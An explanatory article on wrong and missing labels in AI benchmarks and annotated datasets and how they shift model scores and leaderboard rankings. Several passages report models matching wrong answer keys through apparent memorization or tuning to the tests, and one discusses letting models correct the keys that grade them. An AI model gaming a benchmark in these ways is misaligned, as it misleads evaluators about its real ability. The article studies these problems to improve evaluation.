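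Automatic checks can perform far worse than any of these. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) used a program to look for exam questions that had appeared more than once with different keys. Only 2 of the 27 groups of questions it flagged had keys that contradicted each other. In 14 groups, the questions came with different pictures, which the program could not process, and in 9 the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation.

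The statistical methods can't assess an item that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because without variation there is no correlation with other items to calculate. Land and Bikel had to remove 1,685 items on which all the language models gave the same answer. Yue and Vance found their errors in the items that every model gets "wrong", so it makes sense to use their method alongside the statistical ones. The statistical methods can also make a correct key look wrong when an item is very hard. If weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option, the pattern is the same as for a wrong key.

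Training on the test can also hide errors, since a model that has memorized a wrong answer key will match it. In MMLU's law and logic questions, Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 matched the key on 78% of items with a probable error, compared with 38% for similar models. OpenAI noticed the same problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, apparently drawn from the software's release notes.

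These methods can settle little about GPQA-Diamond without specialists. Land and Bikel flagged 6 of the 165 questions they used but did not try to check the flags, because the questions are too difficult for anyone outside the field. A top model that scores 96.3% agrees with the answer key on about 191 of the 198 questions. At most about seven of the key's answers can therefore be wrong, unless the model has memorized wrong answers from the key or shares the question writers' mistakes.

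### Whether models may correct the keys that mark them

The case for letting models correct answer keys is that models are often right and cost little. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 disputes that Yue and Vance settled. OpenAI also argues that better models have made it possible to find faults that were previously too expensive to look for.

Correcting the key to match the models' answers would let those answers influence how the models are graded. Suppose that on 30 items of a 1,000-item test, all the leading models give the same answer, which differs from the key. On 20 of them the key is wrong, and on the other 10 the models share a mistake. Replacing all 30 keys would raise each of these models' scores by 3 percentage points, 1 of which would be undeserved. The test could also no longer detect the shared mistakes, which may be the most useful thing it could reveal.

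Even if people make every decision, a review that covers only disputed items tends to raise scores, because it restores points that models lost unfairly but doesn't remove points they gained unfairly, such as by matching a wrong key or passing a weak test. A model used as an auditor may also be more likely to accept the reasoning of models from the same developer, which would be hard to notice if nobody else checked its work.

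A reasonable compromise is to have models flag items and people decide, preferably before seeing the models' answers. OpenAI's engineers did roughly this on SWE-Bench Pro, forming their own judgment before they read the automatic analysis. Reviewers should also check a random sample of undisputed items and leave out any item they can't settle. Yue and Vance left six questions unresolved, and Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions as a separate set, with notes on the expertise needed to settle them.

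### Cleaned versions and shared names

Auditors can correct or remove the faulty items they find. Gema and colleagues labeled the faults in their 5,700 questions but did not replace MMLU's keys, so they compared models on all the questions and then on only the sound ones. In 2025 Vendrow and colleagues proposed "platinum benchmarks", which Wang and colleagues describe as tests curated to minimize label errors. Such tests are most useful when models score close to 100%. If a model misses 3% of a test and 3% of the keys are wrong, its score doesn't show whether it makes any real mistakes.

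In 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in its mathematics test FrontierMath. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version in June, after people had checked the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of the original 350, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) also gives the 42% figure. The original test contained these errors even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems.

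Each correction creates another version of the test, but people often keep using the old name. Scale AI explains that HLE started with 2,700 public questions and settled at 2,500 after its makers responded to feedback and removed questions that were easy to look up. FutureHouse's vetted subset and HLE-Verified came later. A model that scores 40% on the original HLE might score 47% to 50% on HLE-Verified without having improved. If its developer reports the higher figure simply as "HLE", the model will appear to have overtaken rivals tested on the older version.

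Epoch AI reduces this risk by putting "v2" in the name, listing what it changed and keeping the first version available. Comparing old scores with new ones still requires running the older models again on the corrected test or, if the tester kept every answer and the questions have not changed, marking the old answers with the new key.

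## Wrong and missing labels in knowledge extraction and language annotation

Annotators in knowledge extraction have to find the items they label, whereas someone writing the answer key for a multiple-choice test already has the questions. The annotators have to list every entity, relation or event in a text, and any they overlook are missing from the gold list. If a system finds one of the missing items, its correct answer is counted as an error and lowers its precision.

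### How people and programs make the labels

A labeling project usually starts with written guidelines that define the categories and settle awkward cases, such as whether "Italy" in a football report is a place or a team. Two or more annotators then label the same text independently, and a separate adjudicator resolves their disagreements. This is expensive, so many projects have one person label most of the text, or pay crowd workers, who do small tasks online, instead of trained linguists.

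Distant supervision is even cheaper, because a program labels the text from a database of facts. If the database lists Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, the program gives the label "was born in" to every sentence that contains both names, including "Marie Curie visited Warsaw in 1913". When the database lacks a fact, the program records no relation, even for a sentence that states the fact. According to *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020), Riedel and colleagues found in 2010 that about 31% of the sentence labels they checked in one such dataset were wrong.

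### What agreement between annotators measures

Dataset makers usually support their labels by reporting how often the annotators agreed. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. Suppose two annotators each read 100 sentences and decide whether the sentence states a relation. Each says yes to 20 sentences. They both say yes to 12 and both say no to 72, so they agree on 84%. But if each had picked 20 sentences at random, they would still have agreed on about 68%:

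agreement expected by chance = (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.68

Cohen's kappa, which Gema and colleagues used for their review of MMLU, corrects for chance agreement. For these two annotators it is:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The annotators' agreement was halfway between the two. Fleiss' kappa is the equivalent measure for larger groups of annotators.

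Kappa does not work well when annotators choose where an entity begins and ends. It requires counting the stretches of text that both annotators left unmarked, and there is no natural way to count them. Instead, researchers often treat one annotator's list as the gold list and calculate the other's F1 against it.

High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are right. Annotators who follow the same faulty guideline will make the same mistake, and those who skim the end of a long document will miss the same facts. If a program suggests the labels, annotators may agree on every suggestion without noticing what the program left out.

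### Wrong entity labels in CoNLL-2003

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of Reuters news articles in which annotators marked people, organizations, locations and miscellaneous names. Thousands of papers have used it. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) looked for errors with three groups of models, including the 16 systems from the original 2003 competition. They deliberately kept their own models fairly weak, because a model that reproduces the labels very accurately will also reproduce the errors. When most of the models agreed with each other but not with the corpus's label, a person checked the label and a colleague reviewed the decision.

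The models flagged 3,182 labels, of which 850 were wrong. The reviewers noticed another 470 errors nearby, for a total of 1,320, or 3.8% of the 35,089 labels. The test set had a higher error rate, with 421 errors in 5,648 labels (7.5%). A system with an F1 of 93%, about the best at the time, makes roughly 400 errors on that test, so the answer key contained about as many errors as the system's output.

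Nearly half of the errors were wrong entity types. The table shows four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Original label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | Antwerp, the destination of smuggled heroin, is an organization | Location |
| Wrong boundary | "Ingeborg Helen" is a person | "Ingeborg Helen Markein" |
| Not an entity | "Wednesday" is an organization | No label |
| Wrong sentence break | "Berlin" and "Grand Prix" are separate names | "Berlin Grand Prix" |

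Correcting the test labels lowered every system's F1, but by surprisingly little, at most 1.3 points. Reiss and colleagues reported no change in the ranking, although their detailed results show that a few closely matched systems in the middle changed order. The three newest models did better when the researchers also corrected the training text and retrained them. The best rose from 93.2% on the original data to 94.0% on the corrected data.

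Many errors remained. To build *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) started from the 2020 corrections and linked the names to Wikipedia pages. In a list of football results, for example, "CHINA" links to the page for the national team, so its label should be organization, not location. They also trained models on text that excluded a given group of names, had the models label those names, and checked every disagreement by hand. Their version changes 7.0% of the original labels across the collection and 9.4% in the test part.

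They then trained and tested four systems on each version of the data. FLERT's score rose from 93.9% on the original to 97.0% on CleanCoNLL, while that of an older system, Flair, rose only from 92.8% to 94.2%, so the gap between the two grew from about one point to almost three. The researchers also examined 100 of FLERT's apparent errors on each version. On the original data, 47% were not really the model's errors, compared with 6% on CleanCoNLL.

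The same two people corrected CleanCoNLL's labels and judged the errors, so they may have been too lenient about their own decisions. They estimate from sentences where the versions differ that about 1% of CleanCoNLL's labels are still wrong. *NoiseBench* (2024), which tests how well systems learn from faulty labels, uses CleanCoNLL's test labels as its error-free standard.

### Wrong relation labels in TACRED

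TACRED, released in 2017, has 106,264 sentences, each with two marked phrases. Crowd workers labeled each sentence with one of 41 relations between the phrases or with "no relation". About 80% of the sentences are labeled "no relation". The dataset's creators checked 300 random examples and judged 93.3% of them correct, but the workers' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.54.

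Alt and colleagues looked for errors by running 49 systems on the development and test parts and selecting the examples where at least half of the systems disagreed with the label. Trained annotators changed the labels of about half of these examples, and of 8% to 9% of a control group that most systems had got right. One original label gave Havana as the home of a man who had only been arrested at its airport. Another recorded no family relation between two men whom the sentence describes as cousins.

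The annotators changed 998 of the 15,509 test labels, or 6.4%, and the 49 systems' average F1 rose from 62.1% to 70.1% without any retraining. The increase is probably too large, because the team rechecked the test labels that at least half of the systems had missed but only 427 of the many that most systems had matched. It changed 38 of those 427 too.

Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset. Workers had to get a perfect score on a test, and one in every five sentences they labeled was a check with a known answer. They could also report phrases with the wrong types. In the original project, workers saw only relations that fitted the listed types, so they could not choose the right relation when the Thomas More Law Center was listed as a person. The new labels had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.77 and differed from the old ones in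 23.9% of sentences. Three systems scored an average of 14.3 points higher when trained and tested on the new version.

Stoica and colleagues call all of the changed labels incorrect, but some differ because they changed the definitions. For example, they widened the relation for the city of an organization's headquarters to include any branch there. Their new version of the identity relation covers pairs such as "Holly" and "her", which make up nearly 10% of TACRED. Two of the three systems had an F1 of 0% on the old version and almost 88% on the new one. They also removed almost 14,000 sentences with unclear phrases, which made the test easier.

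A better estimate comes from the relations whose definitions stayed the same. The table gives F1 on those relations:

| System | Old training and test labels | Old training labels, new test labels | New training and test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 72.3% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| C-GCN | 72.6% | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| SpanBERT | 75.0% | 78.9% | 84.9% |

Changing only the test labels added 2 to 4 points, and retraining on the new labels added another 3 to 6. These gains came partly from removing unclear sentences.

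### Missing relations in DocRED

DocRED covers relations that may span a whole document. Its documents come from Wikipedia and contain about 20 entities each. Checking every ordered pair of entities for each of 96 possible relations would take 20 × 19 × 96 = 36,480 decisions per document. DocRED therefore used a recommend-and-revise method. A program suggested about 28 relations per document, most by distant supervision from the database Wikidata and the rest from an extraction model. Annotators then deleted wrong suggestions and were supposed to add missing relations.

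For *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2022), two experts labeled 96 DocRED documents from scratch, spending about half an hour on each. Their labels and DocRED's combined contain 3,308 relations. DocRED alone had 1,214, so about 63% were missing from it. The original annotators had added only 47 relations to the suggestions across all 96 documents.

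Huang and colleagues blame the method, because annotators can check a suggested relation by looking at one pair of entities but have to look at every pair to find the missing ones, which is the work the method was meant to avoid. Most of the relations the annotators added involved an entity from the first three sentences. DocRED also misses more relations about less famous subjects, because Wikidata covers them less well. For example, in the document about the actor Michael Imperioli, DocRED lists him as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not of the less famous *Detroit 1-8-7* and *Mad Dogs*, although the text mentions all four.

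The missing relations distort both precision and recall. ATLOP, a system trained on DocRED, had a precision of 66.3% and a recall of 59.1% on the original labels for these documents. On the fuller labels, its precision rose to 90.3% and its recall fell to 29.5%. Most of its apparent false positives were correct, but it missed far more relations than was apparent from the original labels.

*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) kept the recommend-and-revise method but improved the recommendations by using three newer models to suggest relations for 4,053 documents. Two annotators checked each suggestion, and a third settled disagreements. The team also added relations that follow logically from others, such as the reverse of "sibling". In the documents used for evaluation, the average rose from 12.3 relations per document to 34.7, so about 65% had been missing. This is close to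 the 63% from the experts' labels, and the agreement is hard to explain unless DocRED was missing most of its relations.

The teams disagree about which method is better. Tan and colleagues reviewed the 96 documents that the experts had labeled and judged that 293 of the 2,057 relations the experts added were wrong, compared with 76 of 2,067 in their own version, Re-DocRED. In one document about a school, the experts had mistaken the years after former pupils' names for birth and death dates, so a rugby player who attended from 1991 to 1995 was recorded as having been born in 1991 and died in 1995. Labeling from scratch also cost about three times as much per document as two rounds of checking suggestions.

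These are good reasons to think that Re-DocRED's added relations are more often correct, although its makers did the judging. They are weaker evidence that the list is complete, since annotators only checked what a model had suggested or a rule implied. Annotators agreed fairly well in the first round (kappa 0.73), yet a second round with new suggestions found another six relations per evaluation document. Relations that no model can find may still be missing, which would favor systems similar to the three models that made the suggestions. But JEREX, which played no part in the labeling, gained 13.6 points when the team trained and tested it on Re-DocRED, about as much as the three models did.

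### Why a missing label penalizes the better system

Suppose a document contains ten true relations, but the gold list has only six of them. System A returns all ten, and system B returns just the six on the list. A grader that recognizes every correct match would give these scores:

| System | Precision (gold list) | Recall (gold list) | F1 (gold list) | F1 (all ten true relations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
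| A, returns all ten | 60% | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B, returns the listed six | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The gold list reverses the true order. In general, if the list contains a share *c* of the true facts and no false ones, a perfect system scores:

F1 = 2c ÷ (1 + c)

DocRED's original labels contain about 35% of the relations in Re-DocRED. A system that returned exactly the relations in Re-DocRED would therefore score about 52% on the original labels. KD-DocRE, one of the models that suggested relations for Re-DocRED, scored 64% on the original labels after training on DocRED.

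KD-DocRE could outscore a perfect system because it had learned to leave out the kinds of relations that DocRED's annotators tended to leave out. Training normally treats any unlisted relation as a negative example, so a system learns not to report similar ones. When Tan and colleagues tested KD-DocRE on the fuller labels, it found 32% of the relations after training on the original labels and 69% after training on the fuller ones.

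An LLM that works from written instructions has not been trained on the dataset's omissions. If it reports every relation the text supports, it will lose precision for facts the annotators did not record, and a smaller trained system may score higher by reporting less. But some of an LLM's extra facts may be false, as Huang, Hsu and colleagues found when they checked GPT-3.5's event extractions by hand. A low precision score can reflect either missing labels or false extractions, so someone has to check a sample of the "wrong" extractions against the text to find out which.

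### Word senses and the limit on measured accuracy

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the apparent errors. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied this in a task where the system chooses a word's meaning in context from a list in WordNet, a large lexical database. For years the best systems had scored around 79% to 83% on the standard test. A linguist had already corrected many of the test's labels for a 4,917-item version released in 2022.

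The researchers ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on that version and flagged the 363 items where at least six variants disagreed with the label. Three professional lexicographers then judged each flagged item independently. They did not see which sense was the existing label or which one a model had chosen, but the screen highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or automated systems had considered plausible. The researchers had decided in advance to keep an item if at least two lexicographers chose the same sense. They kept 307 items, 211 of them with a new label, and removed the other 56 because the lexicographers could not answer or agree.

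The corrections often depend on small distinctions between word senses. In a sentence about talks that had gone on "for the past week", the correction changed the label for "week" from a week that starts on Sunday to any seven days. In a sentence about bells "calling the faithful to evensong", it changed the label for "calling" from the sense used for calling a meeting to the one for summoning people.

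The researchers then scored the same answers on the same 4,861 remaining items with three sets of labels:

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC (trained for this task) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH (trained for this task) | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

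SANDWiCH seemed slightly better than all three LLMs under the original labels, but it trails them by about ten points under the 2026 labels. The last round of corrections alone removed almost half of GPT-5.5's apparent errors, changing 190 of its answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong.

GPT-5.5 helped choose the items for review, and reviewers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 disagreed with it. This favors GPT-5.5 and models that give similar answers. The bias does not seem to explain the whole result, since Claude Fable 5 came out after the items had been chosen and still gained 3.3 points from the last round, compared with GPT-5.5's 3.8. The difference between the two models' final scores is too small to distinguish from chance. The 4,554 items that nobody reviewed may contain more errors, although five other model families unanimously disagreed with only 16 of their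 labels.

Philippov and colleagues also used LLMs to relabel SemCor, the collection of 226,036 labeled words on which most of the older systems were trained. They retrained three of these systems, including ConSeC, without changing their design, and each gained several points on tests that had not been relabeled. The new training labels closed roughly half of the gap of about ten points between the strongest older systems and the LLMs. These gains are better evidence for LLM labels than agreement between models would be, because people had labeled the tests.

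### Errors and legitimate disagreement

Antwerp is not an organization, and anyone who reread the sentence would correct the label. In other cases, careful annotators can still disagree after reading the text and the guidelines. "Florida Supreme Court" can be one organization, or a location followed by an organization. In "the flight to Atlanta", the name can refer to the city or its airport. Rücker and Akbik label the full court name as one organization, and they label "Atlanta" as an organization because they take it to mean the airport. A system that makes the opposite choices will lose points even though its labels are also reasonable.

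Annotators can also disagree about whether a text implies a relation. TACRED includes a sentence about a man who is "a native of Potomac". Alt and colleagues accepted both "city of birth" and "city of residence" as labels, while Stoica and colleagues changed the guidelines so that "native" always means birth. A system that answers "city of residence" would be right in one corrected version of TACRED and wrong in the other.

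A 2026 study measured how much such choices can affect a score. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, examined a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. For 2,628 texts they had the labels of two annotators, the gold labels that the project delivered, and new labels from an expert reviewer. They treated each annotator's work as if it were a system's output and scored it against both sets of gold labels:

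| Output | F1 against the delivered labels | F1 against the expert's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.6% | 86.7% |
| Annotator B | 88.8% | 86.8% |

Annotator A scored almost three points higher than annotator B against the delivered labels, but the two were level against the expert's labels. The delivered labels favored A because, under an undocumented rule, the project almost always kept A's version when the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated. Part of A's lead therefore came from comparing A's labels with copies of themselves, and a model's score might change less between the two sets of labels.

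The two annotators disagreed mostly about where a labeled span should start and end, such as whether to include the title in a name or the country code in a phone number. When they marked exactly the same text, they gave it the same type about 97% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing the range of scores that a system gets under different defensible labels. This requires keeping each annotator's work, but most released datasets include only the final labels.

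Dataset makers can also merge categories that people can't reliably tell apart. On the 363 disputed word-sense items, the three lexicographers had a kappa of only 0.54. When Philippov and colleagues grouped closely related senses, agreement among the lexicographers rose, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the full test rose from 95.6% to 98.7%. Merging makes the labels more reliable but discards distinctions that some users need. Re-TACRED, for example, combines belonging to a parent company with voluntary membership of an organization, because annotators often could not distinguish them using a single sentence. Someone building a database of company ownership would need that distinction, but a Re-TACRED score doesn't measure whether a system can make it.

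## How label errors change scores and rankings

A test with errors in its answer key can still rank models correctly if the errors lower every model's score equally. But if some models match the wrong answers in the key more often than others, a worse model can rank above a better one.

### Errors that affect every model in the same way

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of items it really answers correctly, and let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key. The model can earn a point in two ways:

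- It answers correctly and the key is right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the items.
- It answers wrongly and the key contains the same wrong answer. If *q* is the probability that a wrong answer matches a wrong key, this happens on a share (1 − a)eq of the items.

Adding the two gives the score that a tester would observe, apart from chance variation:

observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq

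The formula assumes that items with wrong keys are no harder or easier for the model than the others, and that *q* is the same for every model.

Suppose 6% of the keys are wrong, which is close to the share of faulty questions that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU. With four options, a wrong answer has three places to fall, so *q* is 1/3 if wrong answers spread evenly. Two models with true accuracies of 98% and 95% would then get these scores:

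- 0.98 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.06 × 1/3 = 92.2%
- 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 × 1/3 = 89.4%

Both lose about six points, and the better model stays ahead. Subtracting one formula from the other shows what happens to the gap:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − e − eq)

The factor here is 0.92, so a true gap of 3 points shrinks to about 2.8. On a test with only two options, every wrong answer matches a wrong key, so *q* is 1 and the same 6% of wrong keys shrinks gaps by 12%. On open-ended math problems, where a wrong answer could be almost any number, *q* is close to 0 and gaps shrink by about 6%. Such errors can't reverse the expected order unless at least half of the keys are wrong, but they make real differences harder to detect.

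### Models that match the wrong keys

Real errors are often not independent of the model. A more general formula uses *s* for the model's accuracy on items with sound keys and *r* for the share of wrong keys that its answers match:

observed score = s(1 − e) + re

Suppose the second model is still right on 95% of the sound items but gives the same wrong answer as the key on half of the faulty ones. It then scores 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 92.3%, just ahead of the better model's 92.2%. Its true accuracy is lower than in the first example because it now gets at least half of the faulty items wrong. That accuracy is at most 92.3%, nearly six points below the better model's.

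A model that matches a wrong answer key may have memorized the key during training. Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model that scores answers to help developers train other models, may be an example. It matched the key on 78% of the questions where the key was probably wrong, while similar models matched it on 38%. If 5% of a test's keys are wrong, matching 40 percentage points more of them raises a model's score by 2 points.

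Skywork-Reward V2's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may overlap with the tests. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because the developers have not released the data. The developers may also have tuned the model to do well on these particular tests, and its answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The high match rate appeared only on tests of human preferences. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models did not match wrong answer keys unusually often.

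A model can also match wrong answers in a test's key without having seen the test, if it was trained on data labeled by the same annotators. KD-DocRE, for example, learned to repeat the omissions of DocRED's annotators.

### Errors near the top of a test

Wrong keys matter little for weak models and a great deal for strong ones. The table applies the first formula to a test of 1,000 four-option items with 60 wrong keys:

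| True accuracy | Observed score | Points lost | Points lost on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.2% | 428 | 36 (8%) |
| 80% | 75.6% | 244 | 48 (20%) |
| 95% | 89.4% | 106 | 57 (54%) |
| 98% | 92.2% | 78 | 59 (75%) |
| 100% | 94.0% | 60 | 60 (100%) |

On a 1,000-item test with 60 wrong answer keys, a model with a true accuracy of 98% makes only 20 real mistakes, so three-quarters of the points it loses are for correct answers. A perfect model would score 94%, so any model that scores 96% must be matching some of the wrong keys.

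When models answer nearly all the correctly labeled questions right, the mislabeled ones can determine their ranking. For example, if 6% of a benchmark's questions are mislabeled, two models might both get 99% of the other questions right. If the first model's answers match 10% of the wrong labels and the second's match 40%, the second scores 1.8 points higher because more of its wrong answers are marked correct.

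*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured how label errors are concentrated among the items that models still miss. It used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and 66 image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. People who relabeled the photographs found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers missed.

Making the test longer does not solve the problem. New items written and checked in the same way will have wrong keys at the same rate, so *e*, *s* and *r* stay the same. A longer test only reduces the chance variation around each score. In the example with 92.3% and 92.2%, the worse model would almost certainly score higher on a test of a million items.

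### What happened when researchers corrected image labels

The best-known study of label errors and rankings, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), predates today's language models. It examined ten common test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability, and five crowd workers judged each flagged item selected for review. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. For ImageNet it was 6%, but experts also found many errors among images the program had not flagged, which suggests a rate closer to 20%.

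The researchers then compared 34 classifiers on ImageNet's original and corrected labels. The ranking hardly changed on the whole test, but it changed drastically on the 1,428 images for which the crowd workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, correcting the labels moved NASNet, a large model, from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first.

Part of that reversal is arithmetic, because a model that gives an image's wrong original label cannot also give the corrected one. But the larger models matched the wrong labels more often, perhaps because they learned the annotators' systematic mistakes better. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabeled images made up about 9% of the test instead of 2.9%. Later papers, including the one by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, cite the 2021 study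 as evidence that correcting labels can change how models rank. The rankings changed on the mislabeled images and in simulated tests with more of them, but not on ImageNet as a whole.

The ranking held up fairly well even on a test with many more label errors. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a strong classifier failed to recognize, and about half of them come from ImageNet. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 32% of the ImageNet images that could be checked had no correct label among the accepted answers. About half of the best model's apparent errors were on these images.

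When the study accepted only the objects that people had found in each picture, the best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The rescoring turned 26% of the model's apparent errors into correct answers, but it also turned 13% of its apparent successes into errors, because the model had named objects that were not there.

The study compared the rankings of 103 models before and after correction with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

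tau = 1 − 2 × (share of model pairs that change order)

It was 0.93, so about 3.5% of the pairs changed order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

### A leaderboard that changed after correction

The findings for text-to-SQL benchmarks are much less reassuring. In these tests, a system turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The tester runs the query and compares its result with that of a reference query an annotator wrote.

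*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, part of the widely used BIRD benchmark. It also reports errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%) in a second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent ran test queries and reported suspected errors, and SQL experts made the final decisions.

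In one BIRD example, the question asks about students in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. In a Spider example, the annotator swapped latitude and longitude. About 58% of the faulty examples from each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the database, the most common kind of fault. The totals include ambiguous questions as well as wrong reference queries.

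To see how much the faults matter, the researchers took a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They then ran all 16 open-source agents from the leaderboard that they could reproduce on both versions. Twelve agents gained and four lost, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. The table shows some of the changes in rank:

| Agent | Rank on original examples | Rank on corrected examples |
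|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. The average agent moved five places.

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. The rankings on the original and corrected versions of the sample had a correlation of only 0.32. This estimate is rough because it is based on 16 agents, and it is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.23).

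Some scores fell after the errors were corrected, although every score should have risen if the errors had been independent of the agents. The agents' answers help explain why. In several reference queries, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, an instruction to count each thing only once. CHESS included it and lost points for correct queries. SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, also left it out in two of these examples and got credit until the correction. An agent trained on queries by the same annotators might learn to make the same mistakes, though the study did not test this.

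The result probably overstates the effect of wrong answer keys alone. The researchers also reworded 19 of the questions and changed the background information in 17 examples, so the agents were partly answering clearer questions. When people corrected only the reference queries, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected sample, so the wording mattered too. Each example is worth one point in a sample of 100, so two or three answers can change the order of closely matched agents. GSR's score rose by 3%, but it dropped nine places because many other agents gained more.

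### Two sets of defensible labels

Sometimes two groups of competent people would label the same items differently, and nobody can say which labels are wrong. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied this with MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons in which people judged which of two models' answers was better. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The main analysis used the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other.

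The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, counting cases where only one group called a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Even so, the six models ranked in the same order under both sets of labels. The rankings also matched for six other models on MT-Bench, although the benchmark's creators and recruited experts disagreed on 30.5% of 246 items.

The disagreements mostly canceled out in the averages. Switching from experts to crowd workers moved each model's win rate by at most 2.8 points. The gaps between neighboring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most were too large for the switch to reverse. Jha estimated a 38% chance that the two models 0.8 points apart would swap places, but they did not.

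A longer leaderboard packs more models into the same range. If *p* is the chance that two neighbors swap, and each pair is independent of the others, then for *K* models:

P(at least one swap) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

With evenly spaced models, this reproduces Jha's estimates closely:

| Models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
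| 6 | 4.0 points | about 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | about 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | about 34% | 99.97% |

Jha supports the extrapolation by noting that repeatedly resampling the real items also displaced a model 28% of the time. That match is weaker support than it seems, because the six real models were not evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the same formula gives about 60%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but swaps almost certainly become more likely as gaps shrink. One swap between neighbors may matter little on a list of twenty, unless it changes which model comes first.

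Labels that leave a ranking unchanged can still matter for other uses, such as checking an LLM grader. Developers often do this by measuring how often the grader agrees with people. All three graders that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so the same grader looks better when it is checked against the crowd workers.

On the personal-data benchmark that Kulshreshtha and colleagues studied, replacing the delivered gold labels with an expert's changed the gap between two annotators' scores by 2.95 points, give or take about one. In Hindi, annotator A scored 4.0 points higher than annotator B under the delivered labels and 1.3 points lower under the expert's. The 1.3-point difference is small enough to be chance, so it is safe to conclude that A's lead disappeared, but not that B was better.

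The delivered labels were identical to A's on 83% of the texts and to B's on 76%, while the expert's labels matched each annotator's equally often, on about 71%. A had a higher *r* in the formula because the project had copied some of A's mistakes and habits into the gold labels. A model that marked the boundaries of names and phone numbers as A did would probably have scored higher too, although the study scored only human work.

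### When a ranking survives

Correcting one wrong answer key can lower the leader's score by at most one question and raise its rival's by at most one. A lead is therefore safe if it is more than twice the percentage of wrong keys. Checks of 5,406 MMLU questions found 2.1% of the keys to be wrong, so a lead of more than 4.2 percentage points on those questions is safe if no errors remain undiscovered. On SWE-bench Verified, where at least 16.4% of the tasks are faulty, a safe lead would be about 33 points, far more than ever separates the top models.

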